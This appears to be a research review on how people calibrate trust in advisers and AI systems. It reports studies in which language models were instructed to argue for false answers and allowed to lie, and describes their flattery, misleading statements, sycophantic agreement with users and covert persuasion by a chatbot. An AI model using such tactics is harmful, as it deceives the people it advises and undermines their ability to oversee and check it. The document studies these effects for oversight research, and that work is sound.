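A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser in 66% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, so the judge can rank the two correctly without being told the correct answers. The gap is larger on questions the judge is confident about. If the judge is right 95% of the time on those questions, the agreement rates are 86% and 59%. When the judge is guessing, every adviser agrees half the time, so the judge can't use agreement to compare them.

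The judge must also have a realistic view of their own ability. If a judge who is right 70% of the time believes they are right 90% of the time, they will see each disagreement as the adviser's mistake. Agreement in 66% of cases will then suggest that the adviser is right 70% of the time, when the adviser is actually right 90% of the time.

The method fails badly when the judge and the adviser share errors. An adviser who makes the same mistakes as a 70% accurate judge will always agree with that judge, and will seem better than the independent adviser who is right 90% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people learned how accurate their advisers were even without feedback, provided the errors were independent. When the errors were correlated, people without feedback trusted different advisers than people with feedback did.

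Judges and language models can easily share errors, since a popular misconception is likely to be in the model's training text as well as in the judge's memory. When a judge is confident in a misconception and the model's answer matches it, the judge will mistakenly count the answer as correct and trust the model more.

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to side with the user, is a further complication. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both very rarely challenged it outright. The more an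 adviser seemed to agree, the less manipulative people thought it was, with a correlation of about −0.4.

An adviser that sees the judge's opinion before answering can tailor its answer to match, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. An organisation could prevent this by having the AI commit to an answer before it learns the judge's view, but the two could still agree because they make the same mistakes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so judges may check least carefully the cases that build up the AI's reputation.

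### Losing and regaining faith in algorithms

The experiments above mostly concern human advisers, or artificial ones that stood in for them. People may hold machines to a different standard. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast outcomes such as how well students would do on an MBA course. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. Everyone then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

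People may react this strongly because they expect a machine either to work or to be broken. Suppose someone is 80% sure that an algorithm is flawless and thinks that otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. They expect it to be right 90% of the time, but a single error lowers that to 50%, because a flawless algorithm would not have made the error. This person updates correctly but starts from a mistaken belief, because even the best possible forecast of an uncertain event will often be wrong. This could explain why confidence falls so steeply, but not why people would then bet on a human forecaster with a visibly worse record.

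*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people making numerical estimates gave more weight to identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

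The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model's results were also much more willing to bet on it than people who had. Together, the results suggest that people start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors, at least if the alternative is their own judgment.

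*Watch Me Improve* (Benedikt Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) later tested whether this loss of trust is permanent. It compared human and algorithmic advisers that were either new to participants or familiar from earlier rounds in which they had erred. People relied equally on the two kinds of new adviser, but less on a familiar algorithm than on a familiar human. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with practice. This makes sense because early errors are a poor guide to an adviser that has since improved, though a simple tally would still count them in full. A display of improvement can restore reliance, but a judge would need a fair number of recent results to know whether the system had become good enough.

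Plain experience also helps people learn how good an adviser is. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. An algorithm was right 70% of the time, while people's own forecasts did about as well as chance. Participants received feedback after every round and gradually became less reluctant to use the algorithm. An ideal learner who began with no opinion would expect about 67% accuracy after seeing the algorithm get seven of the first ten right, and would follow it from then on. Participants moved toward using the algorithm more slowly than that. Someone who never used it would get about eight fewer forecasts right over the 40 rounds than someone who always did.

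Feedback can also mislead people when the outcome depends on luck. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real money at stake. People followed the AI's recommendations more often, but this preference weakened when they saw how the investments were performing along the way. The outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. A sensible investment can lose money for months, so a judge who counts each loss as an error can mistake market movements for bad advice.

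*Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss research institute TWI, describes a similar reaction to lotteries. Most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose a lottery for them if it picked the one with the highest expected value. Fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to work out their own preferences. People mostly kept to their decision over the rounds, but a payoff of zero made them more likely to abandon the algorithm that followed their preferences, even though a single zero is almost no evidence of whether the choice was wise.

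Ground-truth feedback, which shows whether the adviser's answer was correct, avoids this problem. The noise returns when an organisation uses results instead, such as whether a recommended experiment worked or whether a piece of code caused an outage that month.

### Attitudes and choices

Most of these experiments measured reliance. Two sets of results from 2026 suggest that people's attitudes to an AI adviser would have poorly predicted how much they relied on it.

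In Maier and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, people rated the AI adviser far more favourably than the human one. Perceived trustworthiness differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a very large difference for research of this kind. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

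Greater trust in the AI may have had little visible effect on donations because the AI and human advisers suggested similar amounts. When advisers suggested a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so trusting the AI more could only move people slightly further towards much the same amount. The AI had apparently adapted its suggestions to the people it was talking to, since it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money. The experiment cannot show whether people relied on the advice appropriately, because there was no correct donation, or how their reliance would change with experience, because each person had only one conversation.

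The other result shows the reverse pattern, influence without trust. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press report, describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London. More than 1,250 people made investments with real money at stake. Most said beforehand that they preferred advice from a human. They decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount. They moved about as far towards the AI's recommendation as towards the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

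*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) had earlier presented two experiments of this design, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 people over 26. The average weight of advice was 0.43, somewhat above the usual 0.3. People mildly preferred human advisers, at about 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. Those with strong preferences took more advice from the source they favoured, but people's stated intentions for using the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did.

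Participants in these experiments repeated the task many times, but an average over all the rounds does not show whether they learned over time. Musso and Kappes also did not assess whether the advice was good, so participants may have been right or wrong to follow it equally from both sources.

In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but neither preference affected how much they changed their forecasts in response to advice. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was. This suggests that people rely heavily on agreement with their own view when they have little other information. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, most people who could choose an adviser picked the professional over the AI, even though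 people who received the AI's recommendations followed them more.

Attitude and behaviour are sometimes related, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.43 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice, though this leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. People who looked at the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust may therefore help by making people check, provided there is evidence they can check.

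A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* also found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but that this preference faded when they were only evaluating the advice. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to follow them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found no bias against algorithms among people evaluating answers to economic questions. Someone who oversees an AI falls between these cases, because they evaluate its output but other people will act on their verdict.

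Musso and Kappes's results give little reason to expect that judges who dislike AI would be harder to persuade once they see a particular recommendation. Hiring such judges may therefore do little to protect an organisation.

### Advisers that argue

Nearly all the advice in the studies of learning was a number, a forecast or a choice between two options. These formats make reliance easy to measure, but they leave out most of what a judge of AI arguments has to deal with.

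When the advice is only a number, judges can compare it with their own first estimate. Someone who guessed 1870 for the Suez Canal and hears 1740 can see the gap and trust the adviser less. An adviser that argues can also explain the date, for example by claiming that engineers dug a first canal in 1740 and the famous one replaced it. If the judge believes this story, 1740 no longer looks implausible, and the judge's trust doesn't fall as it should after an error. Arguments also make agreement a less reliable sign of the adviser's quality, because a judge who has been persuaded now agrees with the adviser and may remember this as a case in which the adviser was right.

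Reasons could also weaken egocentric discounting. If people favour their own opinion because they know the reasons for it, an adviser that explains its own reasons at length removes part of that advantage. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, show how strongly an adviser's arguments can sway people. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other, so taste could not justify choosing the worse one. A chatbot that argued for the better fund raised the share of participants choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that argued for the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to persuade also swayed participants, but significantly less.

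A judge can learn more from a record of arguments than from a record of bare answers, which shows little more than how often an adviser is wrong. The arguments might also reveal that the adviser tends to go wrong when it reasons from a single study or skips a step in a calculation. Experiments with numerical advice cannot measure how well people learn to spot such patterns, because the advice contains no reasoning for them to examine.

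These studies also don't show what happens when an adviser can respond to its own mistakes. Unlike a simple forecast, a conversational system can reply that the question was ambiguous or that the case was a rare exception, and a judge who accepts the excuse may not count the error. Jones and colleagues suggest that conversation could make people better or worse at judging how far to rely on an adviser, because it offers more evidence of the adviser's competence but also more room for rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority.

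## Repeated conversations with AI persuaders, with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn how reliable an adviser is when it can argue for every answer it gives. The adviser was usually a language model, and each participant talked to it five times. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

### Five conversations with feedback

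Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many questions had counterintuitive answers. For example, a helium balloon inside a car that accelerates forwards also moves forwards. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the same assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Conversations could last five minutes but averaged just over one. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations, which established the assistant's track record, covered two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that the participant had confidently got wrong. Depending on the participant's group, the assistant argued for the correct answer in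 all four conversations, in two or in none. In every group it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and it was right about half the time regardless of its record.

In the first experiment, 123 students gave a new answer after each conversation and then saw the correct one. On the last question, which they had been very unsure about, the assistant persuaded them in 95% of cases after a perfect record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after four straight errors. The difference between the perfect record and the four errors was clearly larger than chance would produce, but the differences between the mixed record and the other two were less certain.

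Strong initial trust could explain much of why 61% of people followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times, as with the earlier judge who started from a tally of eight successes and two failures. But it cannot explain why the other groups relied on the assistant more than this one did, so people did learn from the feedback.

Participants did not learn to tell the assistant's true arguments from its false ones. In the last conversation, the assistant persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. After a perfect record, it succeeded in 96% of the cases where it argued for a false answer. If d′ was zero, as these results suggest, the acceptance rates correspond to a criterion c of about −1.6 after a perfect record, −0.8 after a mixed one and −0.3 after four errors. Participants had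 become stricter with an assistant that had a worse record, but they discounted its true and false arguments alike. Their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

### The same conversations without feedback

Another 128 students went through the same procedure without seeing the correct answers. This time the assistant's record made no difference. It persuaded students in 90% of final conversations after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after four straight errors. Reliance also did not rise or fall systematically over the first four conversations.

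Even without feedback, judges can often use how frequently an adviser agrees with them as a clue to its accuracy. A judge who is right 70% of the time would normally agree with an always-right adviser on 70% of questions and with an always-wrong one on 30%. Jones and colleagues removed this difference by having every assistant agree with the participant exactly twice in the first four conversations. A participant who trusted their own confident answers would therefore have credited the always-right and always-wrong assistants with two correct answers each. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could use agreement as a clue, and they did learn about their advisers without feedback.

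In the second experiment, then, people learned nothing from how the assistant argued that changed how much they relied on it. This result doesn't rule out learning without feedback. A judge who knows more than half the answers, and whose adviser makes different mistakes from the judge's own, has a better chance of learning this way than these students did.

### Giving up a correct belief

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

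With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer after the assistant had been right four times, compared with 21% after it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

Feedback thus protected people from an assistant with a bad record, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. Their trust was reasonable, because feedback had just shown them that the assistant was right and they were wrong on two questions they had felt sure about. But a judge who learns to trust a source this way is poorly prepared for its first lie.

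Some participants in this experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's recommended answer. Conversations changed people's final answer 42% of the time, and hints 17%. The assistant's track record also affected whether people followed hints. With feedback, 25% of people followed a final hint after four correct ones, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. On the main measure, whether people adopted the assistant's answer, the track record's effect was not significantly larger in conversations than with hints. On the change in people's confidence, it was larger in conversations, but the difference was barely significant.

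Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned from the source's record the same way in both cases, by noticing how often its answers were right. The arguments then made the assistant more persuasive regardless of its record. If so, older research on advisers that give only numbers or choices is a reasonable guide to how people learn an AI's track record, but it will underestimate how often they follow the AI.

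### Human advisers and GPT-5

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The last question was one that the participant had already answered confidently, and about half of those answers were right.

The table shows how often the adviser won people over in the last conversation of each experiment.

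| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | After a perfect record | After a half-right record | After four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participant confidently right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participant confidently right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
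| 3: one-line hint, participant confidently right | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, participant confidently right | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, participant confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

A perfect record helped GPT-5 a great deal but hardly helped human advisers. Participants noticed that human advisers with a perfect record made few errors, but gave them less credit for it, rating their reliability 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for GPT-5 with the same record.

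Human advisers may have undermined their good records by explaining their answers badly. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A listener who hears this may reasonably doubt the adviser's next answer, even if this one turns out to be correct.

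### How trust begins

In the first conversation, before anyone had seen a track record, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements, while human advisers won 50%. After four correct answers, GPT-5 won 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models, and that evidence of error lowers this trust more than evidence of success raises it.

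This fits the earlier finding that people tend to think well of an algorithm until they see it err. But a starting point of 83% left little room to rise, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. The comparison also favoured the first conversation, where the adviser argued for the truth in about 80% of disagreements, compared with about half in the last one. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which they had assigned true and false answers at random, GPT-5's success rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record. That increase was only just significant, and another reasonable comparison gave a weaker result. People probably do trust an AI somewhat more after a good record, though an AI needs such a record much less than a human adviser would.

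### When the truth has an advantage

If false answers are harder to defend than true ones, a judge might be able to learn about an adviser without feedback. To look for this difference, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with language models in which the truth of the model's answer was unrelated to its track record. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when their answers were true and 71% of the time when they were false.

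Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confident in their first answer. In the fitted model, true answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident, an increase in d′ from almost zero to about 0.5. The advantage grew because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the assistant's success rate fell from 82% to 60% among people who were right, but only from 83% to 77% among those who were wrong.

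The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, people without feedback followed false hints at least as often as true ones during the first four questions. A conversation can expose a false answer, because the participant can ask about a weak step and the assistant may contradict itself. Language models also conceded in 8% of the conversations where they argued for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they argued for a true one. Without the concessions, the overall advantage of true answers fell just short of statistical significance, but it still grew with the participant's confidence.

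This is little help to a judge who cannot check the answer, because such a judge rarely has good reason to be very confident. Participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

Human advisers were worse than GPT-5 at defending falsehoods. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, they persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a d′ of about 0.8 for their listeners. For GPT-5 the rates were 78% and 63%, a d′ of about 0.4, although the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant. The gap between true and false answers was widest when human advisers had to argue against their own first answer. They succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false, compared with 56% and 43% when they argued for their own answer.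 People may find it hard to argue well for a falsehood that they recognise as one.

Language models may argue better for true answers only because those are usually the answers they would have given if nobody had assigned them a side. If so, this advantage would disappear, or even reverse, on questions they would have answered wrongly.

### Noticing errors without distrusting the source

Participants without feedback resisted many of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the last conversation, participants whose assistant had always been wrong relied on it about as much as those whose assistant had always been right.

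Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The study's design may have contributed to this, because the always-wrong assistant contradicted only two of a participant's correct beliefs and endorsed two of their confident mistakes. A participant who counted those endorsements in its favour would have had no reason to think it worse than average.

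In the questionnaires, participants without feedback in the third experiment, unlike those in the second, did not report more errors from the always-wrong assistant than from the always-right one, but they did rate it as more deceptive. Even with feedback, people sometimes followed an assistant they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61% of the time.

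People also could not tell why the assistant was wrong. After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the always-wrong assistant had made errors or had incorrect information (5.7 out of 7 on average), and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer (5.9). In fact, the assistant was following instructions every time and could have answered correctly without them.

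Four errors are too few to show that an adviser is deceptive. An adviser that guessed would get four two-choice questions wrong in a row about 6% of the time, and one that shared common misconceptions would do so more often on questions like these. Ten errors in a row would be very unlikely from guessing, but could still come from either misconceptions or deception. The difference matters because a judge can deal with gaps in an adviser's knowledge by distrusting it on certain topics, whereas a deceptive adviser may mislead on any topic.

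The arguments did contain some clues. Jones and colleagues had a newer language model tag the strategies in all 3,563 conversations. Language models arguing for false answers used less mathematics, appealed to scientific principles less often, and were more likely to say they understood the participant's view before contradicting it.

There is little evidence that participants learned to use these clues. In the second experiment, the advantage of true arguments did not grow over the first four conversations. In the third experiment, it did grow among people without feedback. This could be a sign of learning, but the result depended partly on a group with only 18 disagreements in the fourth conversation.

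Not every clue would carry over to another model. When an assistant's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. A judge might therefore learn from GPT-4.5 to be suspicious of compliments. But on the same questions, GPT-5 used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also made more misleading statements in support of false answers.

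### A ten-question quiz

In another experiment, people did come to rely less on an AI persuader, although nobody told them the answers as they went. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions. The study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues that linked AI persuasion to wording that expresses conviction is the same study under a different title.

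Most quiz takers chatted with a partner for two to three minutes before answering each question. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some questions were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether a share price would be higher in two weeks. Quiz takers were told that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human partners earned a £10 bonus.

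In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. They accepted 88.6% of Claude's true arguments and 45.7% of its false ones. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those who talked to Claude got 82% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. The last two figures average about 69%, so having an adviser that was right half the time left people about as accurate as having no adviser.

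Claude's influence started about 13 percentage points above that of human persuaders and fell by about 1 point with each quiz question, while human influence stayed the same. Claude's influence fell by 1.58 points per question for false arguments and 0.45 for true ones. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar pattern, with falls of 1.29 and 0.43 points.

Claude's wording seems to explain only a little of its advantage. Its chats were about five times as long as those of human persuaders and contained more words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Schoenegger and colleagues analysed length, emotional tone and three kinds of wording together, and only these words of certainty accounted for a significant part of the advantage, about 1.4 points out of roughly 8. DeepSeek used such words even more than Claude but was less persuasive, so other features of the text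 must matter too.

### Discounting or discrimination?

Acceptance of false arguments fell more than acceptance of true ones, so quiz takers might seem to have learned to tell them apart. Combining the average acceptance rates with the slopes gives estimates of the rates for the first and last questions, which can then be used to estimate d′ and c.

| Question | Accepts true arguments | Accepts false arguments | d′ | c |
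|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 53% | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| Tenth | 87% | 39% | 1.40 | −0.41 |

On these figures, most of the change comes from discounting. If d′ had stayed at 1.25 and only the criterion had moved, quiz takers' acceptance of false arguments would still have fallen from 53% to about 42%, so the stricter criterion accounts for about 11 points of the 14-point drop. Acceptance of true arguments fell less because it started near the top of the scale, where the same shift in criterion changes the percentage less.

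In this quiz, where half the arguments were false, the change would raise accuracy from about 69% to 74%. With a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy from about 88% to 85%.

This calculation is only illustrative, because it pools many people and questions as if they were one judge and, for forecasts, counts an argument as true if it followed the recent trend. The result also depends on the slope for true arguments, which was not significantly different from zero. If acceptance of true arguments did not fall, d′ would have risen from about 1.14 to 1.50, and discounting would explain only about half of the fall in acceptance of false arguments. The data are therefore compatible with some real improvement in discrimination.

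Even then, much of the d′ reflects what people already knew. Someone who takes the quiz alone and gets 70% right already separates true answers from false ones with a d′ of about 1.06. The quiz is therefore a weaker measure of how well people judge arguments than the d′ in the table might suggest.

### Why influence fell in the quiz

Quiz takers came to rely less on Claude, but participants in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback did not come to rely less on GPT-4.5. Feedback cannot explain this difference, because the quiz takers learned the correct answers only in the debriefing after all ten questions.

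The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If acceptance of false arguments declined at the same rate as in the quiz, it would fall by only about 6 points between the first conversation and the fifth. The second experiment, with 35 to 50 people in each group, was unlikely to detect so small a drop. Longer sessions give people more time to learn, which makes the learning easier to detect.

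Quiz takers also knew more than participants in the other study. Claude made about five false arguments per quiz, and someone who knew 70% of the answers could have recognised three or four of them as false. In the other study, an always-wrong assistant contradicted a participant's confident correct beliefs only twice before the final conversation. Quiz takers also had a chance of a bonus for accuracy, whereas the other participants had no financial reason to get the answers right.

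Schoenegger and colleagues compared quiz takers' compliance with Claude before and after they caught it in a falsehood, meaning that they stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% for Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% for DeepSeek, but hardly changed for human persuaders. This suggests that people can come to distrust an AI source after spotting a falsehood, which Jones and colleagues' participants did not do without feedback.

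However, people who catch a falsehood probably know more and are more sceptical than others, so they would comply less anyway. Compliance also looks higher before someone's first catch because the questions up to that point, by definition, cannot include a confident rejection of a falsehood. Both problems should also affect the comparison for human persuaders, where compliance barely fell, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop for AI persuaders. But they make the size of that drop an unreliable measure of how much people learned.

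AI persuaders can also lose influence because they concede more often. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, language models abandoned their assigned answer in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. On questions where the model and the participant disagreed, the model succeeded 71% of the time if it kept its assigned answer and 8% if it abandoned it. The extra concessions could therefore lower the success rate by about 5 percentage points between the first and fifth conversations, even if participants learned nothing.

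Models almost never concede except when arguing for something false, so concessions would also make false arguments lose more of their persuasiveness than true ones, as happened in the quiz. This could make the judge's d′ appear to rise. Some of the increase in concessions came from the last conversation of the third experiment, in which GPT-4.5 had to argue for a false answer against someone who confidently knew better. But models may also follow instructions less well as a session grows longer, and Claude likewise kept the whole quiz in memory. Counting Claude's concessions at each question would show how much they contributed. GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, so judges should not expect newer models to help them by conceding.

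Another possible explanation is that Claude repeated itself, and quiz takers may have come to recognise its habits as persuasive tactics, as Friestad and Wright's model would predict. A separate language model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features of style per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for human persuaders. Merely believing that the partner was an AI does not seem to have been enough to make people comply less with false arguments. About half of the people with a human persuader wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance with false arguments did not decline significantly either.

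Quiz takers' trust most likely declined because they knew enough to catch several false arguments and had enough questions for this to matter. The model's concessions may have added to the decline. A study could test this by giving people ten or more of the harder questions without feedback and using a model that never concedes.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Both studies lasted under an hour. For a much longer study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued briefly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its purpose.

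The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted the opinions of people who had used the ordinary chatbot by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

This is weak evidence about recalibration, partly because people encountered few of the arguments. About 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Over eight weeks, users whose chatbot argued in favour averaged 3.0 such conversations, and those whose chatbot argued against averaged 1.8. Both averages are lower than the five conversations that Jones and colleagues' participants had in one sitting.

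The task also differed. Whether a government should pay a basic income is partly a question of values, so there was no correct answer to use for measuring d′ or giving users feedback. Nobody had asked these users to judge the chatbot's arguments, and most of their conversations were about other things. The small effect could mean that they resisted the arguments, or only that a sentence or two in passing is not very persuasive.

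Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than users of the unmodified version did, and they were less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it just as much and used it about as often during the eight weeks. In the shorter experiments, too, people noticed something wrong without becoming measurably less trusting.

Trust had also risen before the covert persuasion began, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, during four weeks in which users planned trips, checked political claims and looked up economic data. Without a measure of the chatbot's accuracy, we cannot tell whether the increase was justified.

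## What long use of automation does to trust and checking

The AI persuasion experiments that measured accuracy all lasted under an hour. Research on other kinds of automation covers longer periods, and since the early 1990s psychologists have tracked how operators' trust changes from trial to trial. Most of these operators watched gauges or searched images rather than weighing arguments. But like the employee who judges thirty AI answers a day, they had to decide how closely to check a system that was usually right.

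### How trust falls and recovers

In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant over three days. Participants could control each of the plant's two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), there were 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, with pump faults introduced on trials 26 and 40. One fault lasted a single trial and the other a whole day's trials, according to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024).

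Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed. It then took several trials to recover. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, which in simple form is:

trust now = φ × trust on the previous trial + effect of the plant's output − effect of faults + random variation

The output and fault terms cover both the current trial and the one before. φ determines how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. Suppose φ is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 3 points on the trial where it happens. If nothing else changes, trust will be 1.8 points below its usual level one trial later, 1.1 points below after two trials and 0.4 after four. With φ at 0.9, it would still be about 2 points below after four trials.

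Raeth and Reising (1998) report in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* that adding events from more than one trial back did not improve the model's fit. Older faults still mattered, but only because they had lowered the trust operators carried into the next trial.

In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) examined how operators' trust related to their use of automation. Trust, confidence in their own manual control, and individual biases together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. An operator who distrusted a pump could run it by hand, but a judge who cannot check an answer has no such alternative, which may be why people in Jones and colleagues' first experiment often followed an assistant they rated as unreliable.

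Operators also monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Lee found this, as did Muir and Moray in 1996. Monitoring less is sensible up to a point, since attention is limited and a reliable machine needs less of it.

### High expectations

Operators usually begin with a favourable view of a machine. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) describes students searching photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable, much as people did in the research on algorithm aversion. Students who were given a reason why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, whether or not it deserved this. An AI that can explain its own mistakes might therefore keep a judge's trust without having earned it.

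Some everyday users of language models react less strongly. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible output from systems such as ChatGPT. About half said that such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the last group had not known about the problem and apparently lost trust when they saw an example in the survey. The answers are self-reports from a single time, so they may not match how anyone's reliance changed.

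Yang and colleagues measured how people's trust in an automated aid changed after each error. In each of 40 trials, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a suggestion from the aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, depending on how the person had answered, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

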